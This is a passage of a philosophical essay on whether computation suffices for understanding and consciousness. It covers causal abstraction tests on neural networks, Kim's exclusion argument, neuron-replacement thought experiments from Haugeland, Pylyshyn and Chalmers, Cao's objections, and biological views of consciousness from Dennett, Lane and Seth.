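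Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Read with one key, the sequence represents a melody; with another, the same melody backwards; and with a third, share prices. The physics doesn't determine which key is correct, so Lerchner infers that the device has no computation of its own. In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and computation comes last, when they attach symbols to their concepts. He says functionalists get this order wrong by supposing that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

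The melody example supports part of this. A sequence of voltages doesn't determine whether it is about music or money, just as the Chinese symbols in Searle's room don't determine their subject for the man who copies them. But the example covers only a single run, like the four minutes of the stone. Chalmers would ask what the device does when someone alters one of the voltages halfway through, and the answer doesn't depend on the key used to interpret the voltages.

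Lerchner's point about 2.0 and 2.1 volts is also too broad, because it would apply to heartbeats. No two heartbeats are exactly alike, so a doctor who counts seventy is treating seventy different events as the same, yet the beating doesn't depend on the doctor. Grouping voltages may be no different, provided that the rest of the circuit responds in the same way to every voltage in the group. Lerchner would reply that the circuit does so because its designers built it to. This is true of laptops, but the designers' intentions are part of the circuit's history, and the circuit would work in the same way if lightning had somehow fused it together.

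Lerchner also claims that concepts require experience. He grants that an algorithm can sort data into clusters without experience, but denies that a cluster of red things is the concept of red unless the system has experienced red. Functionalists reject that requirement, so it can't serve as a premise against functionalism without further support. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, so he does not limit consciousness to living things. Searle said something similar about Martians.

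### Testing for an algorithm by intervention

Chalmers's repairman forces one part of the counter into a new state and watches what the other part does next. AI researchers now do much the same with neural networks, whose makers don't write the algorithm and often don't know what it is. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called artificial neurons. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer before. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted a theory called causal abstraction to these networks. The theory treats an algorithm as a simplified description of a network, which is correct if interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

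Suppose we have trained a network to add three numbers, x, y and z. We suspect that it computes (x + y) + z, first adding x and y and then adding z, and that a certain group of units in the middle of the network holds the sum of x and y. We can't confirm this from the network's answers alone, because a network that computed x + (y + z) would give the same answers.

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm's inner sum is 3 and its output is 6. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the inner sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the inner sum with the 9 from the other run, it should add the third input, 3, to 9 and give 12.

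We then do the same to the network. We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations of the suspected units. Next we run it on 1, 2 and 3, and when the calculation reaches those units, we overwrite their activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the output is 12, the network passes the test. If it is still 6, those units make no difference to the answer. An output of 15 would suggest that they already hold the complete sum, and an output of 9 would suggest that they hold only z.

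One success does not show that the units hold x + y. If they held y + z instead, the second run would give them the value 11, the network would add the 1 from the first run, and the output would again be 12. Changing the second set of inputs to 4, 5 and 7 separates the two hypotheses, because the output will still be 12 if the units hold x + y but 13 if they hold y + z. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

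The test applies Chalmers's conditions. It checks what would happen under changes that don't occur in normal use, and it requires a separate part of the network for each step of the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes causal abstraction as a precise account of the match between causal structure and computation that Chalmers had in mind. The test also gives Searle's opponents a kind of evidence they lacked in 1990, because the experimenters can't make the output 12 just by interpreting it as 12.

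### When the map does the work

Experimenters do decide where to look. Networks rarely keep a quantity in one group of units and more often spread it over a whole layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore search for an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activations into new variables, one of which may be the inner sum. The experimenter applies the map, changes that variable, and reverses the map to turn the result back into activations. In most studies the map is linear, which for Geiger and colleagues amounts to a rotation of the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map.

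Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. Given five assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm for its task, there is an alignment map on which the network carries out the algorithm with perfect accuracy on every interchange intervention. The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are. The second is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. The third is that for every possible output, each layer has activations that would lead to it. The fourth is that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. The fifth is that the network solves the task correctly.

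The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since a layer keeps all the information about its input, a complicated enough map can recover x, y and z from the activations, add x and y, and output the sum as a variable. When the experimenter changes this variable from 3 to 9, the map can compute the new answer, 12, and supply activations that make the network output it. The network passes the test even if no part of it adds x and y before adding z, because the map has done the addition.

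Sutter and colleagues then checked whether they could find such maps in practice. They used untrained networks with random settings, which therefore couldn't do the task. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to determine whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With their most complex maps, the researchers got over 80 per cent accuracy from an untrained network.

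They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm decides which of two patterns the names follow and picks the name accordingly. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. On the largest model, their most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

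These maps are a modern form of Putnam's labels. In both cases someone adds an outside interpretation rich enough to contain the whole computation, and then finds the computation in the object. An untrained network is a better candidate than a stone because it has inputs, separate parts and reliable causal connections, but it still doesn't carry out an algorithm for a task it can't do.

But a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. The researchers describe the perfect map of their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that it fits the cases it was built for but may not fit others. In the first task, their non-linear maps also reached only about 50 per cent accuracy for an unusual algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one go, though the researchers suspect that a more powerful map would have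 succeeded.

So we can reasonably ask for a simple map that also works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how simple it must be, so the choice of map still depends partly on an observer, in Searle's sense. But once the experimenters have fixed a map that is too simple to do the addition itself, whether the network gives 12 is no longer up to them.

### Whether the hardware does all the causing

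Even if a network passes with a simple map and certain units hold the inner sum, someone could still deny that the sum causes the answer. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the general argument for such denials, known as the exclusion argument, mainly with mental states in mind. In our network, some pattern of voltages in a chip realises the inner sum. That pattern, together with the rest of the chip, is sufficient to light up "12" on the screen. If the inner sum is a further cause, then the 12 has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment. It's hard to believe that such a coincidence happens at every step of every computation. So either the inner sum is nothing over and above the voltages on this occasion, or it causes nothing.

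Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wrote that an implemented program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium that implements it, because it has no existence beyond that medium. He saw a difficulty in that people often explain what a computer does by naming its program, such as when they say a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the editor vi and not Emacs. He thought such explanations really refer to the programmer's intentions, and are like explaining that a book starts with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

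Appealing to the programmer's intentions works badly for explaining mistakes. If she means a key to save a document and the key deletes it instead, we explain the deletion by what the program she actually wrote makes the machine do, not by what she intended.

Kim's argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to grant causal powers to brains but not to computations. On Searle's view, a pain can move a hand because it is a physical feature of the brain. But the firing of neurons is sufficient to move the hand, and the motions of molecules are sufficient for the firing. If the inner sum causes nothing because the voltages are sufficient for the effect, then by the same reasoning the pain causes nothing either. Searle can reply that the pain is just the brain's activity at a higher level, but a defender of computational processes can say the same about the inner sum and the voltages.

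Lerchner relies on a premise that Kim also uses, that physical events have physical causes. A logic gate, he writes, switches because the voltage has crossed a threshold and not because anything hurts. He infers that if experience has effects, such as making someone say "I am in pain", it must itself be physical. That may well be right, but a neuron also fires because a voltage has crossed a threshold. So even if pain must be physical to have effects, the premise doesn't settle whether it is the chemistry of neurons or the way they are organised.

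Another reply to Kim starts from a definition of causation. On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. The inner sum counts as a cause, since replacing 3 with 9 changed the result from 6 to 12. The voltages also count, but many small changes to them would have made no difference, because they would still have represented the same value.

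The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It is shown a scarlet card and pecks. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet". In the same way, "because the inner sum was 9" covers every pattern of voltages that would have led to 12 and leaves out the details that didn't matter.

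Kim's supporters object that nobody can change the inner sum without also changing some of the voltages, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Woodward answers that we shouldn't try to hold the voltages fixed, because they are not a rival cause to the sum. Similarly, we don't test whether a football team's win caused a celebration by taking away the win while keeping every goal.

If the sum and the voltages are one process described in two ways, the computation has real causal powers, but none beyond those of the machine.

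### Sloman's virtual machines

Sloman has long defended a similar view of what programmers call virtual machines. The term can mean either a specification, which is abstract like a number and causes nothing, or a running virtual machine, which is a set of interacting processes such as an operating system or a game of chess in progress. Sloman holds that events in a running virtual machine cause other events, both within it and in the physical world.

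File locks are a good example. While one program is using a file, an operating system may lock it so that no other program can delete it. Suppose a woman tries to delete a report that is still open in her word processor. The operating system finds the lock, leaves the disk unchanged and puts an error message on the screen. If she closes the word processor, the operating system removes the lock and she can delete the report.

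The lock is a record in the computer's memory. It could be stored on a different chip, using different electrons, and the outcome would be the same as long as the operating system could still find it. Removing it would change the outcome. An engineer who knew the position of every electron but had no concept of a lock could predict the error message, but she would not see what this refusal had in common with one on another computer.

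Kim could still insist that electrons cause each refusal. Sloman doesn't need to deny this, since the lock never operates without electrons. He only needs to claim that the organisation of the process makes a difference to what happens, and the woman can confirm this by closing her word processor.

This is control power on a very small scale. Searle could accept every detail of the example and still point out that the operating system does not understand what a report is. Since a lock understands nothing, his opponents have to explain why a much larger organisation of such processes would understand anything.

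## Replacing neurons part by part

Searle's opponents can start with a human brain, which both sides agree is enough for understanding, and imagine changing what it is made of while keeping its causal organisation the same. If the person still understands at the end, the organisation was enough, and neurons were only one way of providing it. If not, the understanding must have been lost along the way, and we can ask what losing it would have been like for the person.

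### Haugeland's demon

The philosopher John Haugeland, another of the 27 commentators of 1980, imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer make one another fire, because the chemical messengers between them have stopped working. A tiny and extremely fast demon lives in her brain. Whenever one neuron should have passed a signal to the next, the demon stimulates the next one exactly as the messenger would have. Her neurons fire just as they would in a healthy brain, and she goes on talking as before. The question is whether she still means what she says.

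Searle replied that she does. Her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help from the demon.

His answer implies that understanding doesn't require the chemical messengers, as long as something else has the same effect on the receiving neuron. Searle can accept that, but we can then give the demon more to do. The demon could work out whether each neuron's inputs are strong enough to make it fire, so that the cell only has to fire when he prods it. Later he could replace the cells with notes of when they would have fired. By then he is doing much the same job as the man with the water pipes, whose work Searle says produces no understanding. So Searle has to say that the woman stops understanding somewhere in between, but he couldn't say where because he didn't know how neurons produce understanding.

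### Pylyshyn's chips

In his comment on Searle's paper, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips, each giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the neuron it replaced. He thought that, on Searle's view, the person would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He found this consequence astonishing.

Pylyshyn thought Searle tied intentionality to particular materials. Searle later denied this, so he is committed only to saying that your words might lose their meaning if your neurons were replaced.

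Pylyshyn also pointed out that the man in the Chinese room has a human brain and, according to Searle, still doesn't understand Chinese. So the right material isn't enough, and what the material is doing must also matter. Searle can agree, because he thinks certain brain processes produce understanding, not brain tissue as such. But then he needs to say which features of those processes matter, and their organisation is an obvious candidate.

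### Chalmers's fading experience

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) asked what it would be like to be halfway through such a replacement. His argument is about conscious experience.

Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, how each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states. The definition leaves out what the components are made of. He defends the principle that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. The organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

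Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a man's neurons with a chip. The chip converts the electrical and chemical signals it receives into digital ones, computes a response, and converts the response back. Once the surgeon has replaced two neighbouring neurons, their chips can communicate digitally, so only chips at the edges of the silicon region still need to convert signals. When every neuron has been replaced, no chemical signalling remains between them. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the man is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache.

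1. Suppose that the silicon brain at the end has no experiences, although it has the same functional organisation as the original.
2. A series of brains connects the two. Each differs only slightly from the one before, and all have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. It does not vanish suddenly. If it did, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could wipe out a whole field of experience.
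5. If it fades, a man in the middle of the series sees pale pink but judges that he sees bright red. He is wrong about almost everything he experiences, although he is conscious and his reasoning is unimpaired.
6. Conscious people whose reasoning is unimpaired are not so badly wrong about their own experience.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and the silicon brain is conscious.

A simpler version of the argument appears in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which describes it as a common challenge to theories that deny that the mind is physical. It holds that replacing one neuron makes no difference to a person's consciousness, so replacing them all, one at a time, makes no difference either. This version resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Chalmers avoids this problem because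 he allows that experience might fade gradually. He objects to what that would imply about people whose neurons have been only partly replaced.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the sixth step. Chalmers supports it with familiar cases of fading, such as falling asleep, when people's experience fades but they also stop functioning as if they were wide awake. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the man at the basketball game reasons as well as ever.

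But all this evidence comes from creatures with ordinary brains. Nobody has observed a case where the material changed and the organisation stayed the same, so we don't know whether people's judgements about their experience would remain reliable. Anyone who distrusts a silicon brain's claim to be conscious also has some reason to distrust a brain that is half silicon, since its judgements depend partly on chips. Chalmers presents his argument as a reason to find the alternatives implausible, not as a proof, and I think that is about right.

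Some scientific theories of consciousness have to accept one of those alternatives. Integrated information theory seems to require physical feedback connections, which a digital simulation of a brain may not have. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) applies the argument to this theory by imagining that the connections are replaced as well as the neurons. The patient advocates the theory, and at the end he learns what was done to his brain. Since his behaviour hasn't changed, he will still say that he is conscious, although the theory implies that he isn't.

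### The outcomes Searle allowed

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three possible outcomes of gradually replacing a patient's brain with silicon chips. The chips might preserve both the patient's mental life and her behaviour. Or she might remain conscious while losing control of her body, until she was completely paralysed. Or her consciousness might shrink to nothing while her behaviour stayed the same.

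In the last case, which Chalmers quotes, doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind. Instead she hears her own voice, which she can't control, saying that she sees a red object.

The paralysed patient's brain keeps its productive power but loses its control power, while the brain of the patient whose consciousness disappears keeps only its control power. Chips that leave a patient paralysed have not preserved her brain's functional organisation, so the paralysis case is no objection to Chalmers.

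If a patient could go blind during the replacement while still saying "I see a red object", that would be an objection to the replacement argument. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain would explain the horror she is supposed to feel. Her remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the surgery, when she would have looked at the object calmly. On Searle's own view, some brain process would have to cause the horror, but the neurons are doing nothing new, and he would be unlikely to attribute it to the chips.

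I find this convincing against the story as Searle tells it. He could remove the patient's horror from the story and say that her experience shrinks without her noticing. But she would then be in the same position as the man who sees pink and judges that he sees red, and Searle would have to reject the sixth step of Chalmers's argument.

### Dancing experience

Even if that argument works, it shows only that the silicon brain has experiences of some kind. Perhaps it sees blue where the original saw red. People with partly replaced brains might see various purples, and this wouldn't make them badly wrong about how intense their experiences were or how many shades they could distinguish.

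Chalmers has a second argument for this possibility. Suppose the silicon brain does see blue, and we compare the brains in the series at every ten per cent of the replacement. Ten steps too small to notice can't add up to a change from red to blue, so at least one pair of neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences, even though at most a tenth of their parts differ.

The surgeon now builds a silicon copy of the part that differs and installs it in the first of these two brains as a backup, with a switch between the old circuit and the new one. When someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk should look blue instead of red, and flipping it back and forth should make the colour alternate. But the functional organisation is the same in both positions, so the owner of the brain notices nothing and has no disposition to say "That's odd" or even to pause. Chalmers finds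 it even less plausible that someone paying full attention could miss such a large change.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, did not find this absurd. If the new circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the old one, introspection could fail to register a real difference in experience.

Chalmers responds to this by pointing out that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job. If experience could change without our noticing, the colours we experience might be changing back and forth now. He sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should matter when these small changes don't. But a defender of biology can draw the line at a change in chemistry, which happens when a chip replaces a neuron but not when one molecule replaces another of the same kind.

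Running the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because the man with the switch would report no change whether or not his experience had changed. Dennett makes the same complaint about productive power.

### From consciousness to understanding

Haugeland and Pylyshyn discussed whether people would still mean what they said, while Chalmers discussed whether they would still have experiences. These questions are easy to confuse. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) says Searle argues that a brain's functional organisation is not sufficient for conscious states, but the passage he quotes in support is about intentional states.

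Functionalists can conclude that understanding survives the replacements without Chalmers's argument, because they define understanding by its causal role and each replacement preserves the causal roles. Searle rejects this definition, so an argument against him needs a different premise.

If Searle accepted Chalmers's conclusion, his own connection principle might make it hard for him to deny that the silicon brain understands stories. The principle ties the meaning of unconscious beliefs to conscious thoughts. If Chalmers is right, the silicon brain would have the same conscious thoughts as the original in the same situations, so its beliefs should have the same meaning too.

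Someone who thinks consciousness and understanding are independent could accept the conclusion about experience and deny the one about understanding. But Chalmers's principle preserves every experience, including whatever it is like to follow a story in English instead of copying meaningless shapes. Searle relied on our recognising that difference when he contrasted English with Chinese in the Chinese room.

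### Neurons that fire without affecting one another

So far the replacements have kept the connections between neurons. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, asks what happens without them. He first moves one neuron a few inches outside the skull, then miles away, while fast cables carry signals between it and its old neighbours. Moving the neuron seems harmless. Then he disconnects all the neurons from one another and wires each to a master computer. The computer takes no input and sends signals on a fixed schedule, like the cylinder of a music box, making every neuron fire exactly when it would have fired anyway.

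If the pattern of firing is enough for a mind, this scattered brain has the same experience as the intact one, even if its neurons stretch from Mars to Venus. Worse, suppose the computer has a spare neuron that fires in time with one of yours. The spare and your other neurons form a second collection with the same pattern, so it has your experience too. Neurons in other people's heads sometimes fire in time with yours by chance, and these would combine with your neurons to form still more minds.

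We can avoid these minds by requiring that the neurons make one another fire. Blackmon calls this a spread of activation, as opposed to a mere pattern. But he finds the requirement mysterious, since every neuron does the same thing in either case. Under this requirement, if someone reconnected the neurons and switched off the computer at the same moment, you would wake up, although no neuron had changed what it was doing.

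I don't think the requirement is as strange as he suggests. In an ordinary row of dominoes, each one knocks over the next. We could make a second row fall in the same way by hiding a motor under each domino and timing the motors to go off in order. The two rows look the same as they fall, but if we remove the third domino beforehand, the dominoes after it stay standing only in the first row. The difference is physical, even though no single domino shows it.

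Chalmers's definition of functional organisation already includes this difference, because interfering with one neuron in Blackmon's scattered brain wouldn't affect the others. So the replacement arguments don't imply that the scattered brain has a mind. The scattered brain is a problem, though, for anyone who says that replacement preserves only the pattern of firing.

It is also a problem for Searle's reply to Haugeland. The demon waits for one neuron to fire before he stimulates the next, so the second still depends on the first. If he worked from a timetable instead, he would be doing the master computer's job. The woman's neurons would have the same powers as before, only with more help. If Searle thinks she would no longer understand anything, he has to say that the connections between neurons matter as well as the neurons' own powers.

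### Whether anything else can do a neuron's job

All these stories assume that a chip could do what a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao disputes this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), arguing that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do far more than fire or not fire.

A neuron's activity changes how it responds to later signals. Cao counts these internal changes among the neuron's outputs. Neurons are also sensitive to nitric oxide, which spreads through the surrounding tissue instead of travelling along the connections between neurons, and to ATP, which cells use for both energy and signalling. Non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. A replacement would have to respond to all of this and affect its surroundings in the same ways, and do both fast enough.

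A chip might simulate the chemistry and release the right substances at its edges. But Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Computers can in theory carry out any computation, but not necessarily fast enough or in a device that fits inside a skull.

In her example, the brain's greyish-pink colour does nothing for its functioning, but there is plausibly no set of materials that together look green and can do everything a brain does. A working green brain may therefore be impossible under the laws of nature, and a working silicon brain may be impossible for the same sort of reason.

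Cao's view differs from Searle's and from that of Ned Block, who has more recently argued that the brain's electrochemical signalling may matter for consciousness. As Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness over and above its function, while Cao thinks that biology matters because nothing else can perform the function. Cao says she can accept Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experiences.

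Chalmers had considered something like her objection. If cells such as astrocytes turned out to matter, he would have the surgeon replace them too. And if silicon can't do what a neuron does, he wrote, then no silicon brain has the organisation his principle is about, so this would not refute the principle. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with the view that only systems made of neurons and similar cells can be conscious.

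That defends the principle but makes it less useful for answering questions about computers. It matters a great deal how much of a neuron's activity a replacement has to copy. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine the brain's behavioural capacities, which may be much less than every molecular event. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities in other materials, but has doubts about reproducing the mind as a whole. Engineers have begun to build artificial neurons. *Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit that Mahowald and Douglas presented in 1991, with some of the functional characteristics of a biological neuron. The replacement arguments require a part with all the characteristics that matter, and nobody has a list of those characteristics.

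### What depends on the answer

If such a part is possible, the arguments make it hard to insist that only neurons can support a mind. Searle would have to accept either that people could be systematically wrong about their own experience or that consciousness could vanish suddenly when a surgeon replaced a single cell.

Chalmers extends the reasoning to a case close to the Chinese room. Tiny people could replace the neurons, then take over one another's tasks until a single person was left, keeping written records of the state of every component. Chalmers thinks that if the records preserved the brain's causal organisation, the whole system would have experiences, although the person keeping the records would not share them.

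But the man in Searle's original room follows rules for answering questions about stories, and Searle does not specify that those rules copy the organisation of a brain. The replacement arguments therefore do not show whether the man, or a computer that gives human answers by a quite different method, produces any understanding.

Pelczar goes further and imagines replacing the brain's whole interior at once with a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up the current state of the body's senses, finds the movement listed beside it, and opens the next sheet listed in that row. The body behaves just as it did with its original brain. Most functionalists deny that this machine has a mind, because its inner organisation is nothing like a brain's. Pelczar argues that only the inputs and outputs matter, and he uses a version of the dancing argument to extend this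 to experience. His conclusion would cover many more machines, but it gives up the condition that made the neuron-by-neuron cases persuasive, that everything inside the brain keeps interacting as before.

If no other part can do a neuron's job, gradual replacement with silicon can't begin. It could still be that organisation is all that matters and only living cells can have the right kind. We also couldn't rule out Searle's view that the cells contribute something more, because we could never keep the organisation, remove the cells and see what was missing. A computer with a different organisation might still understand things in its own way, but its defenders would need another argument to show it.

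## What neurons do that a digital computer may not

Searle held that brains have the power to produce understanding, but he could not say which brain processes give them that power. Philosophers and neuroscientists have since proposed several things that neurons might do and computers might not. Dennett proposed speed, which matters for control power. Others have proposed metabolism, the way living cells rebuild themselves, electric fields, activity that runs continuously in time, and physical feedback between neurons. Most of these proposals are about consciousness. A computer that lacked these features might still understand a story without having experiences, unless Searle's connection principle is right and only beings capable of conscious thought can understand anything.

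### Speed

Dennett imagined two machines that run the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If the fast machine needs half a second to work out how to catch a ball, the slow one needs nearly six days. Dennett was willing to say that the fast machine literally has a mind and the slow one does not. He didn't think speed itself had any magical effect, because the slow machine would cope if the outside world slowed down by the same factor.

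The same reasoning might favour neurons over electronics. Dennett thought that only massively parallel hardware could keep up with the world, because millions of channels in a brain work at once, while most computers in 1987 did one thing at a time. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. Over the previous thirty-five years, the computing speed that a given sum could buy had risen tenfold every seven years on average. At that rate the gap would have closed by about 2022, but Sejnowski doubted that existing electronics could close it and thought that computers might have to use light instead.

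Electronics has since reached the figure that Dennett cited. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, announced in 2022, at nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its newer chips are faster. This doesn't mean that one H100 could do the work of a brain, because a multiplication on a chip differs from an event at a synapse, and chips are idle much of the time while numbers arrive from memory. But Dennett's figure is no longer a reason to favor neurons over electronics.

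Dennett also considered that the figure might be far too low. Perhaps each neuron uses its molecules to work out when to fire. A chip that simulated those molecules would be small and fast, but less so than the molecules themselves, so it might fall behind. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that neurons couldn't exploit the molecules' speed. A neuron's electrical pulse is enormously larger than a change in one molecule, so the molecule's effect would have to build up and spread by slow diffusion, which would cancel all the time gained. Other neuroscientists were less sure, but none could describe a faster mechanism. Dennett called the argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

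### How much one neuron computes

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, 2021) tests how deep an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron. The researchers started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the brain's cortex. The model takes in signals at synapses along the cell's branches and calculates, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell fires. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output from its input. Each unit in such a network is supposed to be a simplified neuron, but imitating this one cell took a network of five to eight layers.

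Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses that respond strongly to a chemical signal only if the nearby voltage is already raised. Several signals arriving together on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a later test in which artificial networks learned to imitate human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The networks had 128 units per layer and varied in depth. At every depth, they predicted the human cell's firing less accurately than the rat cell's. The paper's explanation is that human cells have larger, more elaborate branches and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply.

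These experiments measure how complicated a neuron's responses are, not whether a computer can reproduce them. The neurons were computer models, so a digital computer had already calculated everything the networks had to copy. Living neurons may do things the models leave out, such as responding to nitric oxide, one of Cao's examples.

The results do affect how fast a digital copy of the brain would have to be. Suppose a network simulating one neuron needs a million multiplications for each millisecond of activity. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a copy of the whole brain would need nearly 10²⁰ multiplications a second. That is almost a hundred thousand times Sejnowski's estimate, and would require almost a hundred thousand H100s even if moving data between them took no time. Such a machine wouldn't fit inside a robot's head, though it could control the robot by radio.

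But AI researchers have always hoped to avoid copying so much. Dennett gives the example of a program for planning actions that needs information about what is in front of it. Instead of modelling the entire visual system, its designers might use a stand-in that gives one of only 256 possible reports about the scene. If that turned out to be too crude, they could look for a better simplification. Computers can now hold spoken conversations at normal speed without copying any neurons in detail. This doesn't settle Dennett's bet, which was about a robot as clever as C-3PO that would also have to move around and deal with the physical world.

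### Metabolism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) that consciousness depends on our being alive. He borrows the term "biological naturalism" from Searle but uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do, and accepts that computers can have at least some forms of intelligence. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things, but he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

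One of his reasons is that a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its metabolism, the chemistry that supplies it with energy and materials. He cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), which indicates that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If so, some of the pulses that neuroscientists treat as signals also help maintain the cell.

This makes neurons different from the units in an artificial network, but it doesn't show that the housekeeping contributes to experience. A computer could track the harmful oxygen compounds in each simulated neuron and make the neuron fire when they reached a certain level. It would then reproduce the timing of the pulses, although the chip itself would contain none of these compounds.

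The biochemist Nick Lane, whose views Seth also reports, draws a more direct connection to consciousness. Lane thinks that even a bacterium may have a physical basis for feeling, because the voltage across its membrane reflects its condition relative to its surroundings. In more complex creatures, he gives this role to mitochondria, which are descended from bacteria and supply cells with energy. Their electromagnetic fields may influence when neurons fire, and he proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields.

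If Lane is right about anaesthetics, disrupting mitochondria removes consciousness, but so would anything else that stopped neurons from working normally, just as unplugging a computer stops its computation. To show that metabolism makes its own contribution, researchers would have to disturb it without changing the neurons' effects on one another, and find that the person's experience still changed. This would be difficult if, as Lane thinks, the fields affect firing.

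### Self-maintenance

A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory produces cars rather than itself, and a computer doesn't produce itself either.

Seth connects self-production with experience through a theory called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with those that arrive, and revises its guesses to reduce the error. The brain's best guess is what we consciously see.

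The brain also makes predictions about the body, mainly to control it. If it predicts a normal temperature and the body is too cold, it can reduce the error by making the body shiver. Seth thinks emotions and moods depend on these predictions, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas when we see a table, we mostly just learn where it is.

Seth then extends the account down to single cells using the free energy principle. According to this principle, anything that stays alive must keep itself within a small range of possible states, because there are many more states in which it would be dead. An organism can't directly measure how far it is drifting towards disorder, but it can reduce a related quantity called free energy, which under certain mathematical assumptions amounts to the error in its predictions of its sensory input. Seth suggests that cells staying alive and brains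 perceiving the world may therefore be doing the same thing at different scales.

The part about emotions is the most persuasive. Fear, hunger and tiredness are all related to the state of the body, so a theory that ignored the body would have trouble explaining them. The step from the body to the chemistry of cells is weaker. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the larger claims of the free energy principle and its connection with self-production. Bacteria also maintain themselves, and he does not claim that all living things are conscious. He therefore needs something else to distinguish conscious organisms from the rest, and he leaves open what it is. It might be a form of organisation that a machine could also have.

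A laptop partly regulates itself, because it switches on its fan when it gets hot, but it doesn't replace its worn-out parts. Simulating a cell that replaces its own parts wouldn't stop the laptop from wearing out. A robot that made its own spare parts would come closer to maintaining itself as an animal does. Seth's argument seems to require more, since an animal's self-maintenance extends to the neurons that do its thinking. He would accept a suitable living system that wasn't made of carbon.

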